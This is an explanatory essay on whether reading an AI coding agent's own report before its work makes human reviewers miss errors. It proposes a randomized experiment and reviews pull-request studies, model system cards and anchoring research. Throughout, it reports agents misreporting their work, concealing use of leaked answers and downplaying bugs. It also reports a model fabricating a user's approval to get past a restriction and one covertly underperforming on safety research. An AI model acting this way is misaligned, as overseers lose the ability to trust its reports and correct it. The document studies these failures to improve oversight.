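# Does reading an AI agent's own report first make reviewers miss errors in its work?

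## What a reviewer sees, and the experiment that would answer the question

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Agents write code, analyse data, draft documents and fill shopping carts, and they usually hand over the result with a description of what they did. A reviewer then has to decide whether the result is good enough to use, and often reads the description before looking at the work. Reading a confident description first might make reviewers miss errors they would otherwise have found. It might also help them find errors, by showing them where to look or giving them something specific to check.

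Suppose a developer who maintains an online shop asks an agent to make the checkout reject any order whose quantity is not a positive number. The agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change with a title and a description. In the description, the agent reports that it added a check that rejects negative quantities, and that it ran the test suite and every test passed. The code changes appear below the description and cover forty lines in three files. The developer has perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to accept the change or send it back.

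The forty lines of code are the artifact, the work itself. The description is the self-report, the agent's own account of what it did. A discrepancy is a mismatch between the artifact and either the self-report or the task the developer set. The developer therefore has to compare the code with both the description and the request, and the two comparisons reveal different errors. Comparing the description with the request takes much less effort because it involves no code, and a hurried reviewer may be tempted to stop there.

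Code reviewers normally read the description first. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers work through 25 reviews from their own queues. In 23 of them, the reviewer began by building up context, starting with the title and description, and used it to form expectations to check the code against. These were ordinary reviews, not specifically reviews of agents' work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Some of them checked an agent's finished work by skimming its rationale and closing summary of changes. One was satisfied on seeing that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said".

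### Three kinds of discrepancy

Sometimes an agent claims work that it did not do. In the shop example, the check might be missing from the code, or the agent might never have run the tests. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "phantom changes" for code changes that an agent claims but did not make. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from real use. An agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a button on a chart, it only imported the tooltip code and never added the tooltip.

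An agent can make this sort of false claim even when its work is correct. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, define overclaiming as a final response that asserts an action or a level of completion which the evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. By this definition, an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened has overclaimed, even if the file held nothing of interest and the delivered work is correct. Smyth and colleagues also track cases where the agent skips part of the job and does not say so. These omissions belong with the false claims because a reviewer will usually take the silence to mean that the agent did the whole job.

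An agent may also leave some of its work out of the description. Suppose one of the three changed files has nothing to do with quantities. In it, the agent lengthened the time the shop waits for a payment to go through, but it left this change out of the description. Gong and colleagues label this "scope understated". Unrequested changes are a common complaint among developers. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found cases where agents given a narrow task added infrastructure or architectural changes that nobody had asked for, though an agent may disclose such additions.

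Finally, the agent's work can be wrong even when its description is accurate. The shop's owner wanted orders rejected unless the quantity is a positive number. The agent wrote a check that rejects only negative numbers, so an order for zero items still goes through. It described the check as one for negative numbers and truthfully reported that the tests pass. A reviewer who compared the description with the code would find no conflict.

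True statements about tests are probably the most common cover for this kind of error, because developers rely so heavily on tests. Several people interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Passing tests are weak proof when the agent chose them. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the benchmark's hidden tests. In the count of agents' first attempts in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), 59% of the misses came after a clean local test run.

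When an agent's work contains an error, whether its report is also false depends on how much the agent claims. For the shop's new code, "Added a check for negative quantities" is true, but "the checkout now rejects all invalid orders" is false. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The agent had taken every step it listed, but "Done" made the report false because it had pushed to a different repository from the one the pull request was tracking, and so had not delivered what the user wanted.

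### What a reviewer can find without the self-report

A developer who never sees the description can find accurately described errors just as easily. The request and the code are enough to show that an order for zero items gets through. The description might have helped a little, though, since an alert reader could notice that "negative" is not the same as "not positive".

Reviewers can find most unmentioned work too. The payment change is in the code and unrelated to the request, so the developer can object to it without knowing that the agent didn't mention it. The exception is an action that leaves no trace in the artifact. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) compared coding agents' final messages with the logs of the commands they had run and counted, among other things, any destructive commands the agents never mentioned. A reviewer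 who has only the changed files and the description may have no way to discover such a command.

An agent can make false claims about its code or about its process. If it claims to have added the check and has not, the developer can find the gap without reading the claim, because the request already calls for a check. But the developer can't tell from the forty lines whether the agent ran the tests. A developer who never sees the claim that it did has nothing to doubt, and one who does see it needs the command log or has to run the tests again.

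Even rerunning the program may not show what the agent did. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a case where OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the model had run. The file might work, but the model's claim to have seen it work was unfounded, and only the log could show that. Tang and colleagues likewise found sessions in which agents claimed that uploads, tests or deployments had succeeded, but the developer's next message showed otherwise.

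So withholding the self-report prevents the reviewer from detecting one class of discrepancy. It also removes the explanation of why the agent made the change. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) summarises a study by Pascarella and colleagues, which found that the rationale for a change was the most important information code reviewers needed and that they got it mainly from the change description. Any benefit from hiding the description has to be weighed against these losses.

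### Four names for the worry

People who suspect that reading the description first does harm tend to reach for one of four terms, often as if they were interchangeable.

Anchoring happens when a value or claim that someone sees first pulls their later judgment toward it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. If the agent estimates that the fault affected 2% of past orders, the developer may settle on 4%, when they would have estimated 10% from the records alone.

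Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a developer reads that all tests pass and so does not run them.

Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for evidence that fits what a person already believes. After reading that the agent added a check, the developer opens the file, finds the check, and does not look for a route through the checkout that avoids it.

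Priming is weaker and does not require the developer to believe anything. Seeing a word or idea makes related things come to mind more easily, so a description that talks a lot about quantities may make the developer quicker to notice lines about quantities than the line about payments.

All four could be at work in the same ten minutes, and one can seldom tell from a missed error which was responsible. But whether to show, delay or hide the self-report depends first on how well reviewers find errors under each arrangement, and one can measure that without knowing which of the four caused the misses.

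### The experiment

Watching reviewers at work would not be enough, because those who skip the description are likely to differ from those who read it. In the observations by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, the reviewers who skipped the context-building step did so because they already knew the background. A fair comparison needs random assignment. Researchers would recruit people who review this sort of work, give all of them the same artifacts and the task behind each one, and let chance decide which of three conditions each person works under:

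- Report-first: the reviewer reads the self-report, then inspects the artifact and gives a judgment.
- Delayed report: the reviewer inspects the artifact and records a judgment, and only then sees the self-report and may revise.
- Withheld report: the reviewer inspects the artifact and never sees the self-report.

Comparing the report-first group with the withheld group shows the net effect of having the self-report, including both help and harm. Comparing the report-first group's judgments with the delayed group's final judgments shows the effect of order, since both groups have seen the same material by then. Comparing the delayed group's first and second judgments shows what the self-report contributes once a reviewer already has an opinion.

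The researchers would carefully plant discrepancies in some of the artifacts so that they know what there is to find. Smyth and colleagues, who hid defects in files to test agents as reviewers, listed the files and lines that a reader needs to identify each defect. They then confirmed that a model given only those files reported the defect, that it stopped reporting the defect once they had removed it, and that the reader needed every file on the list. A pilot with human reviewers would serve the same purpose here and would let the researchers remove discrepancies that everybody finds or nobody could find.

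Reviewers in the withheld condition cannot find mismatches with a self-report they have not seen, so counting those mismatches against them would make hiding the report look bad however well they reviewed. The main comparison therefore has to count only discrepancies that a reviewer can find by comparing the artifact with the task, such as the missing check, the order for zero items or the stray payment change. False claims about process need a separate score, only for reviewers who see the self-report, and the researchers would also have to supply the command log.

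The sound items need accurate self-reports for a similar reason. In one case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent correctly created four new to-do files but then reported a total of 14 when there were ten. A reviewer who flags that has found a real error in the report, even though the files are fine.

The experiment would record four outcomes. The detection rate is the share of discrepancies that a reviewer finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound work that a reviewer wrongly flags. Neither means much alone, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgments, distinguishes how well a reviewer can tell bad work from good from how readily they call work bad. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to people looking for inaccurate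 or unfair AI outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to monitoring AI systems in general.

When each reviewer accepts or rejects whole artifacts, sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A more negative c means a greater readiness to reject. A reviewer who catches 80% of the bad artifacts and wrongly rejects 20% of the good ones has a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of zero. Another who catches 95% but wrongly rejects 48% also has a d′ of about 1.7 but a c of about −0.8, so this reviewer is more suspicious but no better at telling good artifacts from bad.

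*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, shows that counting only the errors caught can miss the harm done by a detailed account of the work. Five language models each judged 19 restaurant-recommendation tasks, in one version with a correct recommendation and in another with a recommendation that broke one of the user's requirements. The evidence always included the customer review that exposed the fault. Chen and colleagues varied the accompanying account of how the recommender had reached its answer, from no account, through a short summary and a step-by-step walkthrough, to a walkthrough that also claimed to have double-checked the requirement that the bad recommendation broke. They also varied whether each customer review was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described. Detection rose only slightly, from 99.3% with no account to 100% with the most detailed one.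 But in the most susceptible model, wrongful rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed. The two strongest models barely changed. Labelling the customer reviews sharply reduced wrongful rejections but did not eliminate them.

Time matters because the delayed condition adds a step. If those reviewers find more errors, the reason could be the order or the extra minutes, and an organisation that adopts the procedure has to pay for those minutes whichever explanation is right. Confidence matters because a reviewer who misses an error but feels unsure may ask a colleague to look instead of accepting the work.

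The more closely a study from auditing, medicine, code review or agent oversight matches this design, the more we can learn from it about agents' self-reports. Studies can differ from it in who does the reviewing, what reviewers see first (a client's figure or a machine's diagnosis is not quite a self-report), whether the order was randomized, and whether there was any sound work that reviewers could flag by mistake. Chen and colleagues come close on the materials, with planted errors, fixed evidence and both error rates. However, their reviewers were language models, and when they were given an account, they saw it from the start. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when reviewers have to commit to a judgment before reading the account.

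## Records of how accurate agents' descriptions are

The risk of trusting an agent's self-report depends on how often such reports are wrong. The largest count so far comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Gong and colleagues analysed 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in popular public projects. Somebody had either merged each request or closed it without merging.

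### Mismatches in pull requests

Reading that many descriptions against the code by hand was out of the question, so Gong and colleagues computed a similarity score from three comparisons:

- Scope: does the length of the description suit the amount of code that changed?
- File types: if the description mentions tests or documentation, did the agent change any files of that type?
- Task type: does the wording fit the request's label, such as "bug fix" or "new feature"?

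They combined the three as follows:

similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

File types got the most weight because a claim to have changed the tests is easy to verify. A total below 0.61 counted as a strong mismatch. If each comparison runs from 0 to 1, a request that fails only on scope still scores 0.7 and passes, while one that fails completely on file types scores 0.6 and counts as a strong mismatch. In the shop example, an agent that claimed to have added tests without touching a test file would score below the threshold. But an agent that edited the right files and falsely claimed to have added the quantity check would still score high, because the formula does not depend on what the code does.

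Two of the researchers labelled 600 requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, and their labels agreed closely (κ = 0.892, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then chose the cutoff that best reproduced those labels, counting partially aligned requests as aligned, so the score is meant to identify only clear mismatches.

It put 406 of the 23,247 requests, or 1.7%, below the line. The agents differed about twentyfold:

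| Agent | Requests | Strong mismatches | Accepted, mismatched | Accepted, all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

The 1.7% figure is probably too low. On the hand-labelled requests, the score had a precision of 0.742, so about a quarter of the requests below the cutoff were not clear mismatches. Its recall was 0.548, so nearly half of the clear mismatches scored above the cutoff. If these rates hold for the whole set, about 301 of the 406 requests below the cutoff are clear mismatches (406 × 0.742), and the whole set contains about 550 (301 ÷ 0.548), or 2.4%.

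Even 2.4% may be an underestimate. Gong and colleagues chose the 600 requests to cover the range of scores, so low scores were more common in the sample than in the full set, which inflates the recall estimate. The published figures are consistent with 31 requests below the cutoff, 23 of them real mismatches, and another 19 mismatches among the 569 above it. If the same 19-in-569 rate held for all 22,841 requests above the cutoff, about 760 of them would be mismatches, bringing the overall rate to roughly 4.6%. That is likely an overestimate, because the sample also contains disproportionately many middling scores. A rate between 2% and 5%, not counting partial mismatches, seems reasonable, though it rests on a few dozen hand-labelled cases.

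To classify the mismatches, the researchers read 432 requests that they had labelled partially or fully misaligned. In 45.4% the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, in 22.0% it understated the scope, and in 18.8% it was a placeholder or incomplete. These shares over-represent mismatches that the score can detect, because 374 of the 974 requests they labelled were sampled only for their low scores. The mix also varied greatly by agent. Claimed but missing changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's cases, while understated scope made up 52.8% of Cursor's.

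Two other studies from January 2026 compared the same collection of agents' requests with requests written by people. Agents' descriptions matched the code slightly better than people's did in one study and slightly worse in the other. The studies measured different things, and neither measured whether the descriptions were true.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared each description with the changed lines in 24,014 merged requests from agents and 5,081 from people. Agents averaged 0.12 for shared vocabulary and people 0.10. The study also used CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, to turn both texts into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists were. Agents averaged 0.94 on this measure and people 0.93. A score like this shows that a description is on the right topic, but not that it is accurate. "Rejects negative quantities" and "rejects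 quantities that are not positive" would score almost the same against the shop's code, although only one is true. Including only merged requests also removes many of the worst cases, since maintainers merged only 3.4% of the mismatched requests from Copilot.

In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) studied commit messages, the short notes that accompany each saved step of a change. They had a model write a new message from the code alone and measured how similar the original message was to it. Agents scored higher than people, with a median of 0.72 against 0.68. For whole pull requests, Pham and Ghaleb compared the description with the commit messages, and agents scored slightly lower than people, at 0.86 against 0.88. They conclude that agents describe single steps well but are weaker at summarising the whole. However, the comparison for whole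 pull requests doesn't check the description against the code, so an agent that made the same false claim in its commit message and its description would score very well.

These two studies found that agents' descriptions are usually on topic and about as close to the code as people's are, which is compatible with the count by Gong and colleagues that a few per cent are badly wrong. All three sets of figures are also getting old. Pham and Ghaleb date the agents' requests to between December 2024 and July 2025, and the models behind the agents have changed several times since.

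### What developers of the models have measured

None of these three studies could check an agent's claims about how it did the work, such as a claim to have run the tests. A company that trains the model can check these claims because it has transcripts of everything the agent did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports such checks in the system cards it publishes about each new model.

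Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes a test of summaries written after failed work. Anthropic chose transcripts of earlier coding runs that contained plain signs of failure, such as failing tests, missing features or unapproved design decisions, and in which the original model had misled the user in its final summary. It then put each transcript into the new model's context, as if the work were the model's own, and asked for a status report or a pull request description. Some requests were neutral and some opened with praise. A summary counted as dishonest if the model did not tell the user about the failures.

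Earlier Claude models wrote dishonest summaries more than half the time. Digital Applied (2026), in a review of the card for engineering teams, reports a rate of 4.6% for the new model and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The new model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8 and much better than the other Claude models tested.

The 4.6% is not comparable with the 1.7% from GitHub. Every transcript in Anthropic's test contained a failure and had already led one model to mislead its user, which pushes the rate up. But the transcripts were shorter than real ones with similar failures, which may push the rate down, since Anthropic says its models are most likely to fail in this way on long tasks. The comparison between models is more useful because it shows that changing the model can take the rate from two in three to one in twenty. A reviewer who has learned how far to trust one agent's summaries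 therefore knows little about how far to trust the next one's.

Agents still describe their work inaccurately in real use. Anthropic's list of the new model's shortcomings relative to human researchers includes a case where the model claimed to have tested work end to end but hadn't, and another where it drew a conclusion about security from a test it never ran.

Omissions seem harder to get rid of than false claims. In another of Anthropic's tests, models solved problems on the company's internal systems, where it was easy to come across leaked answers. Only two models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, reported seeing leaked information without being asked. Even when the instructions explicitly asked for such reports, Mythos 5 did not give one in about a quarter of the episodes in which it had seen a leak. Instructions that called the use of leaked information "cheating" made every Claude model less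 likely to mention it in the final explanation.

When asked directly afterwards, though, the models admitted it in the vast majority of cases. This may be the most practical result in the card for reviewers, because a quick question to the agent can reveal something its summary left out, provided the reviewer thinks to ask.

Examining the artifact alone may not help, as an example from the new model's training shows. A coding agent was working in a repository whose history contained the finished reference solution. The task did not forbid looking at it, and the agent used it. Its final report presented a clean result without mentioning the reference or the history. A reviewer would have seen sound code and a report with no false statements about the code, and could easily have concluded that the agent had worked out the solution itself.

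Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, shows the same split. The new version falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than previous models. It still used leaked answers in its coding environment without telling the user, at rates similar to earlier models, though well below those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use also found rare fabrications. In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. This was one of the cases in which the model worked around restrictions, which Anthropic says made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

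An agent can also disclose a problem but play it down. Anthropic gave models a small, flawed codebase and asked for a data analysis. In one example, two of 42 user records had no age, and the existing script counted those users as zero years old. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user that it had gone beyond the request. Mythos 5 left the zeros in, called this a "convention" of the existing script, noted that they lowered the averages, and offered to change them. Both reports are true, but someone who reads the second before opening the data may well take the zeros for a deliberate choice rather than a bug.

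An agent can also hide poor work without saying anything false. OpenAI found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some coding tasks when they were presented as safety research, and did not tell the user. Checking each line of such a report would not reveal the problem, because the report leaves it out.

### Do reviewers catch the mismatches?

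On GitHub, maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues classed as strong mismatches, against 80.0% of the rest. The data don't show that reviewers noticed the false descriptions and rejected the work because of them.

Many of the mismatched requests were probably never finished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check whether a request contains any changes, and to look for markers of unfinished work or stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". An agent that opens a request, describes what it plans to do and then stops has produced a severe mismatch. A reviewer can close that request without comparing the description with the code, because there is little or no code. The acceptance figures do not separate these requests from finished ones.

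The result also depends heavily on Copilot, which opened 234 of the 406 mismatched requests. Maintainers accepted eight of those (3.4%). Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for mismatched requests and 82% for the others. This gap is less than half the size of the original one, and most of the remaining mismatched requests came from Codex. For Cursor, Claude Code and Devin, the differences were small or based on only a few cases, and none was statistically significant.

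Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the type of task, the number of files and the amount of code changed, and the association remained. But they did not adjust for code quality. An agent that has misunderstood its task is likely to produce both a poor change and a poor description of it, and a reviewer may reject the change for its bugs without noticing that the description is wrong.

Mismatched requests drew fewer reviews on average than the others (0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64), although both differences were negligible in size. One would expect more written feedback on these requests if reviewers were catching the false claims. The mismatched requests that maintainers merged took longer to merge, 55.8 hours on average against 16.0, which could suggest closer reading. But the hours include all the time when nobody was looking at the request, and the delay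 was clear only for Codex. Mismatched requests from Copilot, Claude Code and Devin were merged faster, but there were very few of them.

Maintainers merged 115 of the mismatched requests. This doesn't show that the descriptions fooled reviewers, because some of those requests were false positives, given the score's precision, and a maintainer who notices a wrong description may still want the code. Measuring how often reviewers catch a mismatch would require reading their comments for mentions of it or, better, planting mismatches in an experiment.

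Research on human-written descriptions is inconclusive. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects, using data from 2019, before coding agents existed. It examined whether each description contained elements that style guides recommend, such as the purpose of the change, an explanation of the code or an account of the testing, and related these to review outcomes. Most of the associations were negligible, and the elements alone explained less than 2% of the variation in any outcome. The odds of a request being merged were 12% to 21% higher when the author explained the code, and 65% to 72% higher when the author specified the kind of feedback they wanted. Describing how the change was tested made no significant difference to merging.

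Yet 60% of the developers whom Pirouzkhah and colleagues surveyed called descriptions very or extremely important. They said descriptions helped them understand a change, find their way around it and look up the reasons for it later. Descriptions could provide these benefits without affecting whether a change gets merged. The study did not measure how many errors reviewers found, so its data might look the same whether descriptions helped reviewers find bugs or led them to miss some.

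### How developers say they use agents' accounts

Before accepting an agent's work, several of the 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues skimmed its closing summary and relied on its plan, which they had often drafted with the agent before it started. They treated a good plan as a sign of good work and assumed that the agent had followed it. One developer looked at the plan, objected to anything they disliked, and didn't care what the agent did between the plan and the finished work.

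A plan is a riskier guide than a final summary in one respect, because the agent writes it before doing the work, so it cannot include any later departures. Suppose the shop's developer had approved a plan to reject every quantity that is not positive. If the code rejected only negative numbers, and so accepted zero, the developer might mistake that check for the planned one and move on.

Few of the developers watched the agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They mostly gave agents small tasks, so there was little to watch. One developer guessed that an agent's stated reasons for its actions were wrong about 10% of the time, and added, "It is very confident, so you don't get to know." If an agent sounds equally sure when it is right and when it is wrong, reviewers can't use its tone to decide which claims to check.

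Some developers checked an agent's work by asking it for more material. One had the agent trace a large pull request through the code and draw a diagram of how data moved, to see whether all the parts were present and connected. Such a diagram can reveal a gap that a summary doesn't mention, but it also comes from the agent, and an error in it would be hard to spot without checking the code. The same developer sometimes gave two different agents the same task and felt more confident when their answers agreed.

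Developers checked an agent's work less closely when the stakes were low and, more worryingly, when they knew least about the subject. Several were willing to let an agent run freely on prototypes. Others trusted it when it used a library or programming language they didn't know, because they had no basis for disagreeing with it. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language the developer hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit".

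One developer read and approved every line of serious software that other systems depended on, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another reviewed agents' changes to existing code more strictly than a person's. Careful reviewers had more and more to read, because each time they asked the agent for a fix, it might alter other parts of the code, and they had to read everything again.

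The interviewees were experienced, heavy users of agents, and 12 of the 17 worked at the same technology company as the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that less experienced people would find the job harder. The interviews record habits rather than error rates, which only controlled studies of people checking agents can measure. But they show that a reviewer may have absorbed the agent's account of the work from the plan well before opening the pull request. In that case, hiding the final description would come too late to prevent a first impression.

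## Theory of why reading the report first could hurt or help

Psychologists have proposed several ways that reading a claim first could distort a later judgment. The proposals differ on what goes wrong, and so on how much a reviewer would gain by reading the claim later. There is also a good argument that reviewers do better when they have the report from the start.

### Anchoring and insufficient adjustment

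In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% in a group that got a 10 and 45% in a group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

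Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number, move towards what they think is right, and stop too soon. The psychologists Epley and Gilovich later described this as a loop in which a person asks whether the current value is plausible, moves it if it isn't, and asks again. In the shop example, the agent estimated that a fault had affected 2% of past orders. A developer who would find anything from 4% to 15% plausible would work upwards from 2% and stop at 4%.

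People can also start from a figure of their own. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the right answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result too little. On this account, delaying the report makes reviewers start from their own first figure instead of the agent's. That should protect them from a bad estimate by the agent, but it should also make them too slow to accept a good one.

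Anchoring may also distort how people judge a report as a whole. People tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the chance of a single event. Suppose an agent lists ten steps, and each independently has a 95% chance of being described accurately. The chance that all ten are accurate is about 60%, but a reviewer who starts from 95% will probably settle on a much higher figure. Having the reviewer read the report later would not correct this error, because it comes from how the reviewer combines the claims.

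If adjusting away from a report takes time, a hurried reviewer should lean on it more heavily. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested that prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 people in total, and time pressure made no difference. In one study, 368 people saw another participant's example answer before estimating things like the height of the tallest redwood. Their answers moved strongly toward the example, but no more so with seven seconds to reply than with unlimited time.

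In two of the four studies, participants used a visual scale or chose between two options instead of typing a number, and the anchoring effect largely disappeared. One of the two had only 60 participants, so I would not rely on it much, but these results suggest that the classic findings may not fully carry over to reviewers, who mostly accept or reject work and only occasionally estimate a quantity.

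### Selective accessibility

In a rival explanation, the selective accessibility model, the anchor changes which facts come to mind. Someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks first considers whether 40,000 could be right, and thinks of expensive cars like Mercedes and BMW. Those cars are still easy to recall when the person estimates the average price, so the estimate comes out high.

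Mussweiler and Strack (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested anchoring on experts. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 mechanics and dealers and asked what it was worth, telling some that he had thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks and others 5,000. The experts could inspect the car as they answered. He also told half of them that a friend thought the figure was wrong, and asked what argued against it. Among the other half, the average valuation was 2,520 marks after the low figure and 3,563 after the high one, a gap of 1,043. Among those asked for counterarguments, the gap was 347 marks.

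Each group had only 15 experts, and some may have been reluctant to contradict a customer. Still, the situation is closer to agent review than the wheel of fortune is. The experts looked at the car itself, but an interested party's claim about it still influenced their judgment.

Warnings seem to be a poor remedy. Mussweiler and Strack cite earlier experiments in which telling people about anchoring, and even which way it would bias them, did not weaken it. A notice above the agent's description warning that it may contain errors would then do little, but asking the reviewer for one way the description could be wrong might help more. However, Mussweiler and Strack also caution that arguing against a claim can make an accurate judgment worse. Most agents' reports are roughly accurate, so some of the reviewer's objections would be false alarms.

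Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, extend the model to people who check others' work and test it in an experiment with auditors. An auditor is supposed to estimate what a client's figure should be, then compare that estimate with the reported figure. An auditor who has already seen the reported figure recalls facts that favour it, which makes the check circular. If the two figures still differ, the auditor considers fewer explanations and too quickly rejects those in which the client is wrong. Code reviewers run the same risk when they form their expectations from the description and then check the code against them, as Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed them doing.

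The model therefore predicts a clear benefit from reading the code before the description. A developer who starts on the code with no claim in mind has no reason to favour facts that support one. Any doubts the code raises will still be fresh when the developer reads the description.

The evidence for the model itself has weakened. In *Anchoring*, Strack, Bahnik and Mussweiler (2016) defended it by pointing to similarities between anchoring and other effects of easily recalled knowledge. But in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) could not reproduce one of the model's main supporting findings. Röseler and colleagues now regard the model as falsified.

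The evidence for the anchoring effect is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 measurements and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after correction for publication bias. The effect was smaller or absent for random numbers, for numbers on a different scale from the estimate, and for numbers that people had merely seen. It was also weaker when people had an incentive to be accurate or some help against the bias, which suggests that payments and warnings may reduce anchoring even though they failed in early studies.

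A number that just happens to be nearby may have no effect on people's judgments. *Seemingly incidental anchoring* (Dogerlioglu-Demir and Koçaş, 2014) reported that numbers in people's surroundings changed what they would pay for things, but Shanks and colleagues found no such effect when they repeated the work in 2020. If that is right, reading that 212 tests passed should not influence the developer's estimate of how many orders a fault affected. The agent's own estimate of how many orders were affected could still influence it, so hiding that estimate until the developer has made one seems sensible whichever explanation of anchoring is correct.

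### The curse of knowledge

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty people have in judging something as they would have without knowing what they know. A reviewer who reads the description first may therefore think the code is clearer than it is.

Suppose the agent's new function for checking quantities returns "true" when an order is bad. A developer who has read in the report that the function rejects negative quantities may overlook this, because they already know what the function is for. A developer who hasn't read the report would have to work out what "true" means, and might then notice that another part of the shop's code treats "true" as good. The report's description is accurate, and the first developer could miss the error without being especially trusting, simply because they no longer have to work out the code themselves.

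Telling reviewers to ignore a report they have already read should not help, because they can't unread it. Having them examine the work before they read the report should help if they don't already know the agent's plan, as a developer who drafted it with the agent would.

The curse of knowledge is also a reason to have reviewers write down their first judgment. People tend to overestimate how much they knew before they learned the answer. A developer who was puzzled by a function and then reads a tidy explanation of it may remember having understood it all along. Writing down the confusion before reading the explanation would prevent that.

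### Narrowed attention

A description also affects where the reviewer looks. In the shop example, the description covers quantities but not the longer wait for payments, so a developer with ten minutes will probably spend most of them checking quantities. This can happen even if the developer distrusts the description, because testing the agent's claims uses up the time.

If the main problem is that the report directs reviewers' attention, those who read it first should miss faults mostly in the parts of the work it doesn't mention, and may even catch more faults than other reviewers in the parts it does. Selective accessibility predicts that they will also miss faults in the parts it mentions, because they recall reasons to agree with the report there. Researchers could test these explanations against each other by planting the same fault in the same file for every reviewer and varying whether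 the report mentions that file.

Reviewers who read the report only after a first look at the agent's work examine the work once without the report's guidance and once with it, which should be better than either alone. How much better depends on the size of the work. A reviewer can easily read forty lines without guidance, but with four thousand lines may spend the first ten minutes on files that hardly matter and have less time to check the agent's claims.

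### The case for reading the report first

Tversky and Kahneman deliberately gave people uninformative numbers from a wheel, but an agent's estimate is usually based on some evidence, such as a query of the shop's order records. A reviewer who starts from that estimate will often end up closer to the truth than one who starts from a guess. Tversky and Kahneman describe mental shortcuts of this kind as usually effective.

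The report also contains specific claims that a reviewer can test. If the tests are quick to run, a reviewer can check "All tests pass" in a minute, and any failure clearly disproves it. The agent's explanation of why it made a change can be just as useful for finding faults, because some code is wrong only given what it is meant to do. For example, a developer who does not know that the shop lets staff enter returns as negative quantities cannot see that the new check will block them, but might notice if the agent's description mentions returns.

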